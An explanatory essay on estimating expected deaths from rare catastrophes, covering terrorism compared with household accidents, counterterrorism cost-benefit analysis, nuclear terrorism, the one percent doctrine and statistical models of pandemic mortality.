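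The same reasoning applies to threats. If a 1 in a trillion yearly chance of extinction puts 10¹⁶ future lives at risk, the expected loss is 10,000 lives a year, the same as from the steady killer. Almost anyone can invent a danger that nobody can show to be less likely than 1 in a trillion. A government that accepted this reasoning could move money from road safety to whichever danger was claimed to have the largest expected loss.

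One reply is that the probability should fall as the claimed stakes rise. Someone who threatens to kill a trillion people is less believable than someone who threatens to kill ten. If the probability falls faster than the stakes grow, a larger threat is less worrying, which is reason enough to dismiss many invented threats. But that rate of decline is an assumption about the world, and it may be false for real dangers. Under a power law with a tail exponent below 1, the chance of exceeding a given size falls more slowly than the size grows, up to any cap on size.

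Others put a limit on how bad any outcome can be. Ayres and Sandilya (1986), in *Catastrophe avoidance and risk aversion*, worked out what such a limit implies for spending. If a catastrophe can destroy at most everything of value, then removing a 0.1 per cent chance of it is worth at most about 0.1 per cent of everything, so the mugger can no longer win by naming larger numbers. But Ayres and Sandilya saw the limit as a problem, because it makes protection against improbable catastrophes look like poor value. A limit also implies that another billion deaths hardly matter once a disaster is bad enough.

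The simplest reply is to ignore very small probabilities. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring anything below 1 in 10,000, roughly the chance that a healthy man of 56 would die within the day, because such men don't worry about it. This stops the mugger, but whether the rule ignores a real danger then depends on how people divide it up. A 1 in 20,000 yearly chance of disaster is below Buffon's threshold, but over a century it adds up to about 1 in 200, well above it. Each year, a thousand unrelated dangers of that size have about a 5 per cent chance of producing at least one disaster, and the rule would ignore every one of them.

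Many serious risks are unlike the mugging. Homeowners reasonably insure against fires that have less than a 1 per cent chance of happening in a given year, and the estimate for giant asteroids is based on how often they have struck. The evidence about extinction caused by AI is weaker, and informed people's probabilities differ by factors of thousands. Multiplying one of those probabilities by the number of deaths gives a result no more reliable than the probability itself. A government can still act on such a danger, but it needs a reason for believing the probability that would be just as convincing if far fewer lives were at stake.

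## Is terrorism a smaller danger than furniture and bathtubs?

In the years after September 2001, terrorists killed fewer Americans each year on average than falling furniture or bathtubs did. If the count includes the attacks of 11 September, the average for terrorism is higher than for furniture but not for bathtubs. Expected deaths could be much higher than these recorded averages, mainly because nobody knows how likely terrorists are to explode a nuclear weapon.

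### Furniture, lawnmowers and bathtubs

Shaver's claim was right for the period he chose. Falling televisions, furniture and appliances killed 349 Americans from 2000 to 2011, according to Vancouver Is Awesome's *When cows bedding and furniture attack*. That is about 29 a year, compared with the 5 to 10 a year that Alexander gave for terrorism after the attacks. But 84 per cent of those killed were children. Only about 5 adults a year died this way, so furniture was probably no more dangerous to adults than terrorism was.

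In December 2017 the Royal Statistical Society chose 69, the average number of Americans killed each year by lawnmowers, as its International Statistic of the Year. The comparable figure for immigrant jihadist terrorists was two. According to the BBC's *Kim Kardashian's tweet on lawnmower deaths is awarded stat of the year*, Kardashian had posted the figures that January in response to President Trump's proposed migrant ban. Fenton and Neil (2018), in *Are lawnmowers a greater risk than terrorists?*, objected that the terrorism figure left out the roughly 3,000 deaths of 11 September. The figure also left out terrorists who were not jihadist immigrants, so it had some bearing on the ban but very little on terrorism in general.

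In Reason's *Why We Should Fear Bathtubs More Than Terrorists*, John Mueller, a political scientist at Ohio State University, puts an American's yearly chance of dying in a bathtub at about 1 in a million and in a terrorist attack at about 1 in 3.5 million. The comparison includes the 11 September attacks. In a country of 310 million people, those odds amount to about 310 bathtub deaths and 90 terrorism deaths a year.

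We can also compare them by how often an attack that kills 3,000 Americans would have to happen to match the deaths from each cause alone.

| Cause | US deaths per year | Attacks killing 3,000 needed to match it |
|---|---|---|
| Televisions, furniture and appliances | 29 | 1 in 103 years |
| Lawnmowers | 69 | 1 in 43 years |
| Bathtubs | about 310 | 1 in 10 years |
| Road crashes (2025) | 36,640 | 12 a year |

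The United States has had one such attack since 1968, when the main database of terrorist attacks begins. If the rate is stable, one attack in 58 years is compatible, at 95 per cent confidence, with a true rate anywhere from about one in 10 years to one in 2,300 years. The American record therefore doesn't show whether terrorism is a bigger danger than furniture or lawnmowers. On that record, attacks of this size are unlikely to kill more people on average than bathtubs do, and a death toll close to that of cars is ruled out.

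### Terrorism deaths in 2025

Terrorists killed 5,582 people worldwide in 2025, according to the Institute for Economics & Peace's *Global Terrorism Index 2026*. This was 28 per cent fewer than in 2024 and about half the peak of 10,882 in 2015. In Western countries, however, deaths rose from 15 to 57. Of these, 28 were in the United States, its highest total since 2019 and almost exactly the number of people killed by falling furniture in an average year.

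Only 1 per cent of terrorism deaths occurred outside countries affected by conflict. In Burkina Faso, deaths fell by 45 per cent but still numbered about 840, in a population of roughly 23 million. A resident's risk was about 1 in 28,000, more than 400 times an American's. The bathtub comparison would probably not reassure people there, and writers who use it usually have peaceful countries in mind.

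### How likely is another attack as deadly as 11 September?

Clauset, Young and Gleditsch (2007), in *On the Frequency of Severe Terrorist Events*, analysed 9,101 deadly attacks around the world since 1968. The average attack killed 4.35 people. The deadliest, on New York on 11 September 2001, killed 2,749, about 7 per cent of all the deaths. (The database counts the attacks on Washington and Pennsylvania separately.) A power law fitted the attacks that killed at least 12 people. The reported exponent, 2.38, is for the chance of an exact toll. The exponent for the chance of exceeding a toll, α, is one lower, or 1.38, so attacks above a given toll become about 2.6 times rarer when that toll doubles.

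Clauset and Woodard (2013), in *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events*, then estimated how likely an attack at least as deadly as the one on New York was. They removed the New York attack from a set of 13,274 deadly attacks from 1968 to 2007 and drew 10,000 random samples from the rest, allowing the same attack to appear more than once. They fitted a curve to the larger attacks in each sample, used it to calculate the chance of at least one attack killing 2,749 or more people, and averaged the results.

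A shorter calculation gives nearly the same answer. The database has 994 attacks that killed at least 10 people. If α is 1.4, each had about a 1 in 2,600 chance of killing at least 2,749 people, which is (10/2749)^1.4. The chance that at least one of the 994 would do so is about 32 per cent.

Clauset and Woodard also tried the lognormal and the stretched exponential, two curves that fall faster than a power law at the extreme end. They made forecasts for 2012 to 2021 under three assumptions about the number of deadly attacks per year.

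| Curve fitted to attacks killing 10 or more | 1968–2007 | 2012–2021, 400 attacks a year | 2012–2021, 2,000 a year | 2012–2021, 10,000 a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 30% | 12% | 46% | 94% |
| Stretched exponential | 19% | 7% | 31% | 82% |
| Lognormal | 11% | 4% | 19% | 64% |

When they used the data to determine where the power law begins, the estimate for 1968 to 2007 rose to 35 per cent, with a 90 per cent interval from 18 to 67 per cent. They concluded that the New York attack was not a statistical fluke.

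No attack that deadly happened between 2012 and 2021, or in the four years after. This is weak evidence against the forecast, because even under the power law, assuming 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the chance of no such attack was 54 per cent. Two attacks since 2012 killed more than 1,000 people: Islamic State's massacre of captured recruits at Camp Speicher in Iraq in 2014, and Hamas's attack on Israel in 2023. With α at 1.4 and 2,000 deadly attacks a year, we would expect two or three attacks of that size in a decade.

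Reich and Porter (2013), in *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"*, showed how much the result depends on which attacks count as large. When they fitted a more flexible curve to attacks with more than 10 deaths, it gave a 9 per cent chance of an attack like the one on New York in the 40 years. The chance fell to 1 per cent when they used only the 102 attacks with more than 50 deaths, and to almost zero with the 33 that killed more than 100. They compared relying on the smaller attacks to forecasting tropical storms from data on thunderstorms, and doubted that 853 attacks were comparable to 11 September.

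That is a fair doubt, but later attacks are evidence against the lowest estimate. Under Reich and Porter's central fit to the 33 deadliest attacks, only about 1 in 50,000 attacks that kill more than 100 people would kill over 1,000. Two attacks have since killed over 1,000 people. Both were mass killings by large armed groups and could arguably be classed as acts of war, but the database already contained many attacks from wars.

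Mohler (2013), in a discussion with the same title, found a similar problem with bombings. A single power law gave a 37 per cent chance that a bombing would have killed as many as the New York attack, but a curve that bent for the 43 deadliest bombings gave about 4 per cent. Mohler added that most of the range in the forecasts comes from the number of attacks, which can change greatly within a few years. Clauset and Woodard (2013) replied that flexible curves can fit chance patterns in a small sample, and that only the power law had a published explanation of how such a pattern could arise. They accepted that statistics offers no clear way to choose between the models.

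Newer research also supports a power-law pattern. In *Fundamental patterns and predictions of event size distributions in modern wars*, Spagat, Johnson and van Weezel (2018) fitted power laws separately to 60 terrorist groups, using 16,399 attacks from 1998 to 2016. The exponents clustered around 1.5 in the form used here. They also studied 273 armed conflicts and argued that even those with only small attacks so far could produce very large ones. Their method predicted the mix of attack sizes in other conflicts fairly well, but was less accurate for the largest attacks, where there was little data.

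Even if the power law is right, it does not make terrorism a leading cause of death. With α at 1.4 and the average attack rate for 1968 to 2007, an attack that kills at least 2,749 people would happen about once a century worldwide and kill about 9,600 people on average. Attacks of that size would therefore cause roughly 90 expected deaths a year worldwide, fewer than bathtubs cause in the United States alone. If a third of those 90 deaths were American, these attacks would kill about as many Americans a year as furniture does. At 2,000 deadly attacks a year, the expected worldwide deaths from attacks of that size would rise to about 600 a year.

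### How many attacks must security spending prevent?

Mueller and the engineer Mark Stewart accept that terrorists will attack again. Their complaint is that the United States pays far too much to make a small risk smaller. Mueller and Stewart (2014), in *Evaluating Counterterrorism Spending*, use four quantities: the losses from a successful attack, the likelihood of one, the share of the risk that security removes, and the cost of that security. Spending breaks even when

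attacks per year without security = cost per year ÷ (loss per attack × share of risk removed)

Mueller and Stewart put the cost at $75 billion a year, their estimate of the increase in the country's domestic counterterrorism spending since before the 2001 attacks. This includes $15 billion for intelligence and $10 billion for state and local governments. In Slate, they assume that all security together reduces the risk by 95 per cent. They attribute 50 percentage points of this reduction to older measures and public vigilance, and 45 to the extra spending.

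| Loss per attack | Example | Attacks per year needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | bomb like the one that failed in Times Square in 2010 | 1,667 |
| $1 billion | a much larger bomb | 167 |
| $5 billion | London bombings of 2005 | 33 |
| $200 billion (assumed) | attack like 11 September | 0.83 |
| $2 trillion (assumed) | nuclear explosion in a city | 0.083 |

The first two results come from Mueller and Stewart's *Balancing the Risks, Benefits, and Costs of Homeland Security* (2011). They write in Nieman Watchdog that preventing one London-sized attack a year would return 3 cents on the dollar. The last two rows apply their formula to losses assumed here for illustration.

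This argument is much better than the one about furniture because it counts the attacks that security might prevent as well as those that have happened, and compares them with what the security costs. It is convincing for small and medium attacks. To justify the extra spending by car bombs alone, more than four a day would otherwise have to go off in American cities, and nothing suggests that they would. The argument is less decisive about catastrophes. The spending would pay for itself if there would otherwise be five attacks like 11 September every six years, or one nuclear explosion every twelve. Those rates also seem too high, but judging them requires a guess about how often rare events would happen.

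Mueller and Stewart also compare terrorism with the limits that safety regulators use. In a passage that Schneier quotes in *Terrorist Attacks and Comparable Risks, Part 1*, they say regulators generally accept a yearly risk of death below 1 in a million or 1 in 2 million. The risk from terrorism, 1 in 3.5 million, is below both limits. But these limits cover the risk to one person, and the Dutch rules for chemical plants had a separate test for accidents that could kill many.

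### Unstable totals and adversaries who adapt

Several commentators replied to the bathtub comparison in 2017. Justin Fox, a columnist for Bloomberg View, repeated Taleb's objection to comparing household accidents with fat-tailed risks. He warned that even 50 years of terrorism data may not predict the next year, and quoted the risk researcher Baruch Fischhoff, who said, "People who just look at the average are doing the analysis wrong."

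The data partly support Fox. Clauset and Woodard counted 180 deadly attacks in 1999 and 3,555 in 2006, with much of the rise in Iraq and Afghanistan. Since 2007, terrorism deaths in Iraq have fallen by 99 per cent. Deaths from household accidents don't rise and fall this sharply. But the worldwide yearly total of terrorism deaths has stayed between 5,582 and 10,882 since 2007, because falls in some countries have partly offset rises in others. Instability alone also doesn't show that the average is too low.

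Terrorists also choose their targets and learn from failure. As Taleb wrote in his reply to the Royal Statistical Society, "Your lawnmower is not trying to kill you." Fenton and Neil add that terrorism deaths would rise drastically without extreme security measures. If so, a low death toll is no argument for cutting security, just as Nigeria's eight Ebola deaths were no argument against tracing contacts.

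Mueller and Stewart answer this objection in *Terrorism and Bathtubs*. Islamist extremists have killed about six people a year in the United States since 2001, and Mueller and Stewart think the number is this low mainly because there are very few terrorists there to stop.

According to the Global Terrorism Index, security services in the West stopped 68 per cent of the plots that involved only adults from 2022 to 2025. If all of those plots had gone ahead, there would have been about three times as many attacks. Assuming they were as deadly as the others, we can roughly estimate the effect by tripling the American toll for 2025, which gives about 90 deaths, still well below the number from bathtubs. This estimate may be too high because many of the plots would have failed anyway. It may also be too low, because it leaves out people whom security deterred from plotting and assumes that the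 plots police stopped were no more ambitious than the rest. In 2006 British police arrested men who planned to blow up at least seven airliners over the Atlantic, which could have killed well over a thousand people, as many as die in American bathtubs over several years.

Adaptation weakens the case for some security measures too. If guards at a stadium cause an attacker to choose a shopping centre instead, they have protected the stadium without saving any lives overall. This is partly why Mueller and Stewart's assumption that the extra spending removes 45 points of the risk is generous.

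### Fear and political order

In the column that prompted Fox's, Janan Ganesh of the Financial Times argued that political violence attacks the institutions that hold a society together. He wrote that bathroom deaths could multiply by 50 without threatening civil order, but terrorism could not. Kenneth Anderson, a law professor, developed the point in *The Bathtub Fallacy and Risks of Terrorism* (2017), written for the national security site Lawfare. He stressed that the argument concerns consequences and does not depend on terrorism being more wicked than an accident.

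Ganesh is right that death counts leave out some of the harm. Share prices in New York fell sharply after 11 September, while those in London recovered the day after the July 2005 bombings, so larger attacks seem to do more economic damage. But much of the political damage comes from how governments respond. The United States chose to invade Iraq in 2003, and another attack of the same size need not lead to a war. If the harm from overreacting counts as part of the danger of terrorism, each overreaction becomes a reason to spend more on counterterrorism. Mueller and Stewart (2011) note in *Terror, Security, and Money* that voters have often accepted a restrained response.

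Fox also argued that bathtubs are useful and terrorists aren't. This explains why people put up with bathtubs, and it means nobody would lose anything worthwhile if terrorism disappeared. It doesn't show how much people should spend or give up to get rid of terrorism.

Anderson objects that relying on averages ends the analysis too early. He asks what security measure could be justified if the central fact is that an American's yearly chance of dying from terrorism was 1 in 4 million between 1970 and 2013. Some measures still could be. That risk is about 80 deaths a year in a country of 320 million. If saving a life is worth $10 million, a high figure by the standards of American regulators, eliminating those deaths is worth $800 million a year. A measure that prevented a tenth of them would be justified if it cost less than $80 million a year. A budget of $75 billion would not be justified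 unless it prevented much worse attacks than those on record or protected something besides lives.

Fear is the most obvious candidate for a harm that death counts miss. It is unpleasant and can make people act dangerously, as when Americans drove instead of flying in 2001. Fox cites a study of the 2013 Boston Marathon bombing, which found that people who followed news of it for six or more hours a day in the next week had more acute stress than people who had been directly exposed to it. An attack can therefore hurt millions of people who were never in danger, and a complete account of its harm should include them.

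Reassurance alone would justify spending $75 billion a year only if each of 300 million Americans valued it at $250 a year and the spending actually reassured them. Armed guards and constant warnings may instead make people more afraid. If fear comes from a mistaken belief about the danger, accurate information may be a much cheaper remedy. Fischhoff warns that officials who simply dismiss people's fears lose credibility, so a table of bathtub deaths is probably a poor way to provide that information.

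### Nuclear terrorism

The largest gap in the record is a nuclear attack. No terrorist has ever exploded a nuclear weapon, so the recorded average is zero deaths per year. Suppose one bomb in an American city would kill 100,000 people and cause $2 trillion in losses, including the value of the lives lost. The real numbers would depend on the bomb and where it exploded.

The break-even probability is the yearly chance at which expected deaths from the bomb equal those from a common cause. For furniture it is about 1 in 3,400, for bathtubs about 1 in 320, and for American road crashes about 37 per cent. The next table shows results for several guesses at the yearly chance. The last column uses Mueller and Stewart's assumption that the extra security removes 45 per cent of the risk.

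| Yearly chance of the explosion | Expected deaths per year | Most that the security is worth per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | 0.1 | $0.9 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | $90 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | $900 million |
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | $9 billion |

From the first row to the last, the bomb's expected deaths per year rise from far below furniture's to well above bathtubs', and only the guess at the probability of an attack changes. The toll is uncertain too, but a bomb that killed a million people instead of 100,000 would only multiply expected deaths by ten. About 80 years without such an attack do little to narrow the range, since the rule of three still allows up to 3,700 expected deaths a year. But they do make it very unlikely that nuclear terrorism is as big a danger to Americans as driving, unless the bomb would kill far more than 100,000 people or the danger has recently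 grown.

Mueller thinks terrorists are extremely unlikely to carry out a nuclear attack. In his book *Atomic Obsession* (2010), he listed about twenty obstacles a terrorist group would have to overcome, from obtaining enough uranium to delivering the bomb without being caught. Even with a 50 per cent chance of overcoming each one, the group would succeed less than once in a million attempts.

The multiplication is a useful corrective to vivid stories about stolen bombs, but its result depends on each step being about as hard for one group as for another. A group with skilled engineers and help from inside a weapons programme might find all the steps easier. If it had a 90 per cent chance at each of the twenty steps, it would succeed about 12 per cent of the time. Someone who thinks the next group to try has a 10 per cent chance of being that capable should put that group's chance of success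 at about 1.2 per cent, more than 10,000 times Mueller's figure. These numbers are also guesses, but they show that a small doubt about how hard the steps are can greatly raise the estimate.

### The one percent doctrine

The one percent doctrine treats an unprecedented attack as certain, whereas an average of recorded deaths treats it as impossible. In his 2006 book *The One Percent Doctrine*, the journalist Ron Suskind reported that Vice President Dick Cheney set out the rule in November 2001. Cheney said that if there was a 1 per cent chance that Pakistani scientists were helping al-Qaeda build a nuclear weapon, the government had to respond as if it were a certainty.

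A 1 per cent chance of 100,000 deaths is 1,000 expected deaths, which is more than three years of American bathtub deaths and a good reason to act. But under the doctrine, the government would respond as if all 100,000 deaths were certain. Suppose an invasion would remove the danger and kill 5,000 people. Under the doctrine, it appears to save 95,000 lives on balance, but it actually adds 4,000 expected deaths, because it kills 5,000 people to prevent 1,000 expected deaths. The doctrine also gives the government no way to choose between a 1 per cent threat and a 50 per cent threat when it can deal with only one.

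In an abstract that Schneier reproduces in *Counterterrorism Security Cost-Benefit Analysis* (2011), Mueller and Stewart accuse officials who assess terrorism of concentrating on worst cases and of adding probabilities when they should multiply them. If a plot needs three independent steps, each with a 10 per cent chance of success, adding gives 30 per cent, while multiplying gives the correct answer, 0.1 per cent.

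Cheney's rule is easier to defend as a rule about when to investigate. Finding out what a few scientists are doing costs little compared with a war, and may show whether the chance is really 1 per cent, close to zero, or high enough to justify more drastic action.

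## How many people do pandemics kill in an average year?

Unlike nuclear terrorist attacks, which have never happened, pandemics have killed millions of people many times, and researchers have used this record to estimate expected deaths. Most estimates are between 0.7 million and 2.5 million a year worldwide, though in most years pandemics kill far fewer people than that. Even 2.5 million is about a third of the 7.36 million deaths a year from tobacco.

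### From an exceedance curve to an average

These estimates often start from an exceedance curve, like the one Dutch officials used for chemical plants. For pandemics, the curve gives the yearly chance of at least a given number of deaths worldwide, and the area under it is the expected deaths per year. If each year's pandemic deaths are numbered from one upwards, death number 10 million happens only in years when the toll reaches 10 million. If the chance of that is 4.2 per cent, this one death adds 0.042 to the average. The area under the curve is the sum of these chances for every possible death, which is the whole average.

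*Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, by Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, gives enough points on its curve for respiratory pandemics to make a rough estimate of average deaths per year by hand.

| Part of the toll | Average chance per year of reaching it | Adds to expected deaths per year |
|---|---|---|
| First million deaths | 6.6% | 0.07 million |
| 1 to 10 million | 5.2% | 0.47 million |
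| 10 to 25 million | 3.4% | 0.51 million |
| 25 to 100 million | 1.3% | 0.97 million |
| Beyond 100 million | below 0.6% | 0.47 million |

The total is about 2.5 million deaths a year, which matches the reported average. The last row understates how much the largest pandemics matter, because a pandemic that kills 150 million people also adds to every row above it. In the simulations behind the curve, pandemics with more than 100 million deaths are 0.6 per cent of events but cause 45 per cent of all deaths.

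### Fitted curves and simulated pandemics

Fan, Jamison and Summers (2017), in *Pandemic risk*, gave an earlier, lower estimate of about 720,000 deaths a year from influenza pandemics alone. They found six moderate flu pandemics since the 1700s, each of which killed 0.03 to 0.08 per cent of the world's people, equivalent to 2 to 6 million people in 2017. They based the chance of a pandemic like the one in 1918 partly on an insurance-industry model, with a yearly chance of 0.5 to 1 per cent. They then fitted a power-law curve with a tail exponent (α) of about 1.3. Severe pandemics account for about 95 per cent of their average, and moderate ones for about 37,000 deaths a year.

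Madhav's team, most of whom have worked for the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, simulated 100,000 versions of next year. For each version, a computer randomly draws how many new epidemics begin, where they start, and how contagious and deadly the viruses are. It then simulates how each virus spreads as people travel between countries, governments restrict contact and vaccines arrive. In one simulated pandemic from an earlier version of the study (Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues, 2023), a virus starts in Turkey, infects 1.8 billion people and kills about 83 million, although a vaccine is ready within a year.

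Of the 2.5 million expected deaths a year, influenza causes 1.6 million and new coronaviruses cause 0.89 million. The influenza figure is more than twice the one from Fan and colleagues. A pandemic at least as deadly as COVID-19 has a 2 to 3 per cent chance of starting each year, or one every 33 to 50 years on average. But in 90 per cent of simulated years, there are fewer than about 1,400 deaths. Pandemics that kill more than 50 million people make up 1.4 per cent of events and cause 68 per cent of the deaths.

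Madhav and colleagues give no margin of error for the average. They could have calculated one by comparing different samples of the simulated years, but it would have been misleadingly narrow because it would have covered only the error from running too few simulations, not errors in their assumptions about viruses and governments. Much of the code is proprietary, so outsiders can't easily check those assumptions by rerunning the model.

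### How many people died in 1918 and from COVID-19?

Estimates for the 1918 influenza pandemic range from 17 million to 100 million deaths. The low end is hard to believe. Fan and colleagues point out that about 14 million people died in India, which had only 18 per cent of the world's population, so a worldwide total of 20 million would leave too few deaths everywhere else. Scaled to today's population, 20 to 100 million deaths would be roughly 87 to 433 million. This fivefold uncertainty carries over to any average that depends on 1918.

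Governments reported 5.4 million COVID-19 deaths in 2020 and 2021. Researchers working with WHO estimated 14.8 million excess deaths, meaning deaths from all causes above the number expected from earlier trends. Excess deaths include people who died because hospitals were overloaded. They were about ten times the reported number in India but only 1.1 times in the United States. Madhav and colleagues interpret 11 to 12 million of the excess deaths as caused by the virus itself, a division the WHO researchers didn't make.

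The 14.8 million excess deaths over the two years average 7.4 million a year, almost exactly as many as tobacco causes. But tobacco kills that many every year, while a pandemic as deadly as COVID-19 may come only once in 33 to 50 years. If each one killed 14.8 million people, such pandemics would average 0.3 to 0.45 million deaths a year. Most of the estimated 2.5 million deaths a year must therefore come from pandemics much worse than COVID-19.

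### The REPPARE critique

*When models and reality clash* (2024), which REPPARE wrote for New Zealand's Royal Commission on COVID-19, argues that those worse pandemics mostly aren't realistic. REPPARE is a research group at the University of Leeds that questions the evidence behind international spending on pandemic preparedness.

REPPARE's best objection is that a virus like the one in 1918 would now kill a smaller share of those it infected, because most of the people who died then probably had bacterial pneumonia on top of influenza, and doctors can now treat that pneumonia with antibiotics. Antibiotics wouldn't help much, though, if the virus could kill without a bacterial infection or if hospitals ran out of them. REPPARE also goes too far in saying that the model fails to account for better health care, because the simulations include vaccines and other modern measures. But the model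 does allow influenza to kill up to 29 per cent of those infected, and the studies behind its fatality rates include one from 1932.

REPPARE also objects that no known respiratory pandemic has been as large as the ones that produce most of the average. That is wrong if tolls grow with population, because the 1918 pandemic would be that large today. The group also finds it anomalous that such rare events could have a higher yearly average than tuberculosis, which kills 1.3 million people a year. It isn't anomalous, because a 1 per cent yearly chance of at least 68 million deaths, which is one point on the model's curve, alone adds at least 680,000 deaths a year.

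Part of the confusion comes from a table in the 2023 version, which gives a pandemic like 1918's less than a 1 per cent chance per decade, far below the chance on the main curve. Madhav and colleagues based the table on a separate set of results that counts only the deaths governments would report, while the average of 2.5 million counts all deaths. The table was a poor benchmark for 1918 because the estimates for that pandemic include many deaths that nobody reported at the time.

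It is fairer to compare the curve with what has happened since. At 4.2 per cent a year, we would expect between four and five respiratory pandemics with at least 10 million deaths from 1918 to 2025. There were two, the 1918 pandemic and COVID-19, after adjusting deaths to today's population. If the model is right, the chance of two or fewer is about 16 per cent. If the count starts in 1921, after the 1918 pandemic had ended, there was only one, and the chance of one or none is about 6 per cent. This suggests that the model may be too pessimistic, but a century is too short to be sure, and the result again depends on whether the count starts before or after a disaster.

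A third objection is that detection has improved. Fifty years ago, doctors couldn't tell most small outbreaks apart from ordinary illness, so some of the apparent increase in outbreaks must come from genetic tests and better reporting. REPPARE also shows that a steep rise in outbreak deaths in one earlier study depended on two Ebola epidemics. These are good reasons to doubt that outbreaks are rapidly getting worse. They matter less for the average of 2.5 million deaths a year, because the simulations don't fully include such a trend.

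REPPARE's last main complaint is that the model counts deaths rather than years of life lost. COVID-19 mostly killed old people, while malaria mostly kills young children, so the same number of deaths can mean far more years lost to malaria. In the simulations, about 44 per cent of those who die are under 40, which REPPARE thinks is an outdated pattern taken from 1918. Counting years of life would make pandemics look worse relative to tobacco, which mostly kills older people, if that pattern is right, but less important relative to malaria if future pandemics resemble COVID-19.

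The modellers had answered part of this criticism in advance. In an article for the Center for Global Development, they accepted that 2.5 million deaths a year might seem too high and explained that rare, severe pandemics cause most of these deaths. That is how the average can be so far above an ordinary year's toll, but it doesn't show that the largest pandemics are as likely as the model assumes. The later version of the study keeps the figure. It acknowledges that better diagnosis can distort the record, but says this can happen in either direction because doctors find more small outbreaks and also more of the cases in large ones.

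The model's average would be about 1.4 million deaths a year without pandemics that kill more than 100 million people, and about 0.8 million without those that kill more than 50 million. The lower figure is close to the estimate from Fan and colleagues. Someone who accepts REPPARE's view of the largest pandemics should still expect several hundred thousand deaths a year.

### The average of 72 epidemics

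Cirillo and Taleb used historical death tolls instead of simulated diseases. They listed 72 epidemics that each killed more than 1,000 people, from the plague of Athens in 429 BC to the first months of COVID-19. The median toll was 76,000 and the mean was 4.9 million. The Black Death caused about 39 per cent of the deaths on the list. Together with the plague of Justinian in the sixth century and the 1918 influenza, it caused about 73 per cent.

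They fitted a power law to the 25 epidemics that killed more than about 200,000 people. Their estimate of ξ, which is 1/α, was 1.62, so α is about 0.62. The average is then infinite unless there is a cap, and here the cap is the world's population. To allow for it, they stretched the scale. If H is the world's population and L is the smallest toll counted, a toll of Y becomes

Z = L − H ln((H − Y)/(H − L))

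Converting Y to Z hardly changes a toll far below H. The Black Death's 137.5 million deaths, for example, become 138.7 million. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit, so an ordinary power law can describe Z even though Y cannot exceed H. Fitting the power law and converting the results back into real deaths gives an average per epidemic, called the shadow mean because it isn't visible in the data. For the larger epidemics, the shadow mean is 20.1 million deaths, compared with a recorded average of 13.9 million. When smaller epidemics are included, the shadow mean is 7 million and the recorded average is 4.9 million.

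The estimate of ξ has a standard error of 0.52, so the data are compatible with values from about 0.6 to 2.6. At the lower end, α would be about 1.7 and the average would be finite without any cap, a possibility Cirillo and Taleb recognise. ξ stayed above 1 when they randomly changed every toll by up to 20 per cent and, in a separate test, when they removed up to seven epidemics at a time.

Corral (2020) replied in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics* that removing some epidemics cannot make up for others that were never on the list. Between the Japanese smallpox epidemic of 735 and the year 1485, the list has only one entry, the Black Death. After 2000 it has about one every two years. The list also omits ten epidemics, each with more than 10,000 deaths, that appear in one history of epidemics in Spain. Historians are more likely to have recorded the largest epidemics, so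 the list probably overstates the average toll per epidemic and understates how many there were, and these errors partly cancel in an average per year.

Corral also found that a lognormal distribution fits the death tolls as well as a power law does. The apparent α rises from 0.34 for epidemics above 33,000 deaths to 0.45 for those above 360,000, and it passes 1 for the very largest. Artificial data drawn from a lognormal show the same rise. A power law does have some theoretical support. If people respond to a growing epidemic in a way that keeps each patient infecting about one other person, a simple model of contagion gives a power law with α of 0.5. Corral considers this plausible but doesn't think it strengthens the historical evidence.

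A lognormal has a thinner tail than a power law, but the average toll it implies is still high. If we use Corral's fitted lognormal and assume that no epidemic can kill more than the world's population, the average is about 14 million, twice the mean from Cirillo and Taleb. Corral also asked how many people COVID-19 would eventually kill, given that it had already killed a million. The answer depends more on the choice of curve than on the data. The 18 past epidemics that reached that size killed 21 million on average, but the lognormal gives 109 million, and a power law with α below 1 and no cap gives infinity.

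As a rough check on the other estimates, we can multiply 7 million deaths per epidemic by the number of epidemics per year. The list includes about 0.1 epidemics a year from 1485 to 2000 and about 0.5 a year since then, which gives 0.7 to 3.5 million deaths a year. The upper figure is probably too high for natural epidemics, because most of the extra ones recorded since 2000 were small.

But the 7 million is also too low in one respect, because it doesn't adjust for population growth. Cirillo and Taleb's adjusted tolls add up to about 6.1 billion deaths in 2,450 years, or 2.5 million a year. The plague of Justinian and the Black Death account for four-fifths of those deaths, and antibiotics can now cure plague. For 1485 to 2000, the adjusted tolls average about 1.5 million deaths a year.

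### Four centuries of epidemics

*Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) used a larger record of 395 epidemics from 1600 to 1945. It measured intensity, which is deaths per year divided by the world's population, and found a power-law tail with α of about 0.7. The fit excluded later epidemics because vaccines and treatments had ended some of them. The estimates therefore describe a world without much modern medicine. REPPARE criticizes the simulations for the same reason.

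The number of epidemics per year varied ninefold, so Marani and colleagues let it change over time. At the frequency around 1918, they would expect a pandemic as intense as that one every 91 years. At the frequency from 2000 to 2019, they would expect one every 400 years. They currently expect a pandemic as intense as COVID-19 every 59 years. If new diseases emerged three times as often, which they consider possible within decades, they would expect a 1918-like pandemic every 127 years.

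The figure for COVID-19 is fairly close to the 33 to 50 years that Madhav and colleagues give, even though the two studies measure severity differently. Their estimates differ much more for the largest pandemics, and that difference has a much larger effect on the average. In the simulations, a pandemic that kills at least 80 million people, near the low end of the toll a pandemic like 1918's would have today, happens about every 120 years.

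The choice of period matters even more. *Can a pandemic cause human extinction?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, uses records compiled by Marani and colleagues and adjusts them for unrecorded deaths. From 1500 to 2023, epidemics killed an average of 0.236 per cent of the world's people each year, or about 19 million at today's population. If the count starts in 1900, the figure is 2.28 million.

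The later figure is the better guide. In the 1500s, diseases from Europe, Asia and Africa killed a huge share of the people in the Americas, who had never been exposed to them. No comparably large population is so isolated today. The post's estimate of early deaths also rests on a guess about how many went unrecorded, including an assumption that the records for the 1500s contain fewer than one death in ten.

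Dollar estimates vary less. Glennerster, Snyder and Tan (2022), in *The Value of Pandemic Preparedness*, used the frequencies from Marani and colleagues to estimate expected losses of $800 billion a year. Fan and colleagues, who counted only influenza, estimated $500 billion.

### Pandemics beside tobacco and roads

| | Deaths per year | Source |
|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, average for 2020 and 2021 | 7.4 million | WHO excess deaths |
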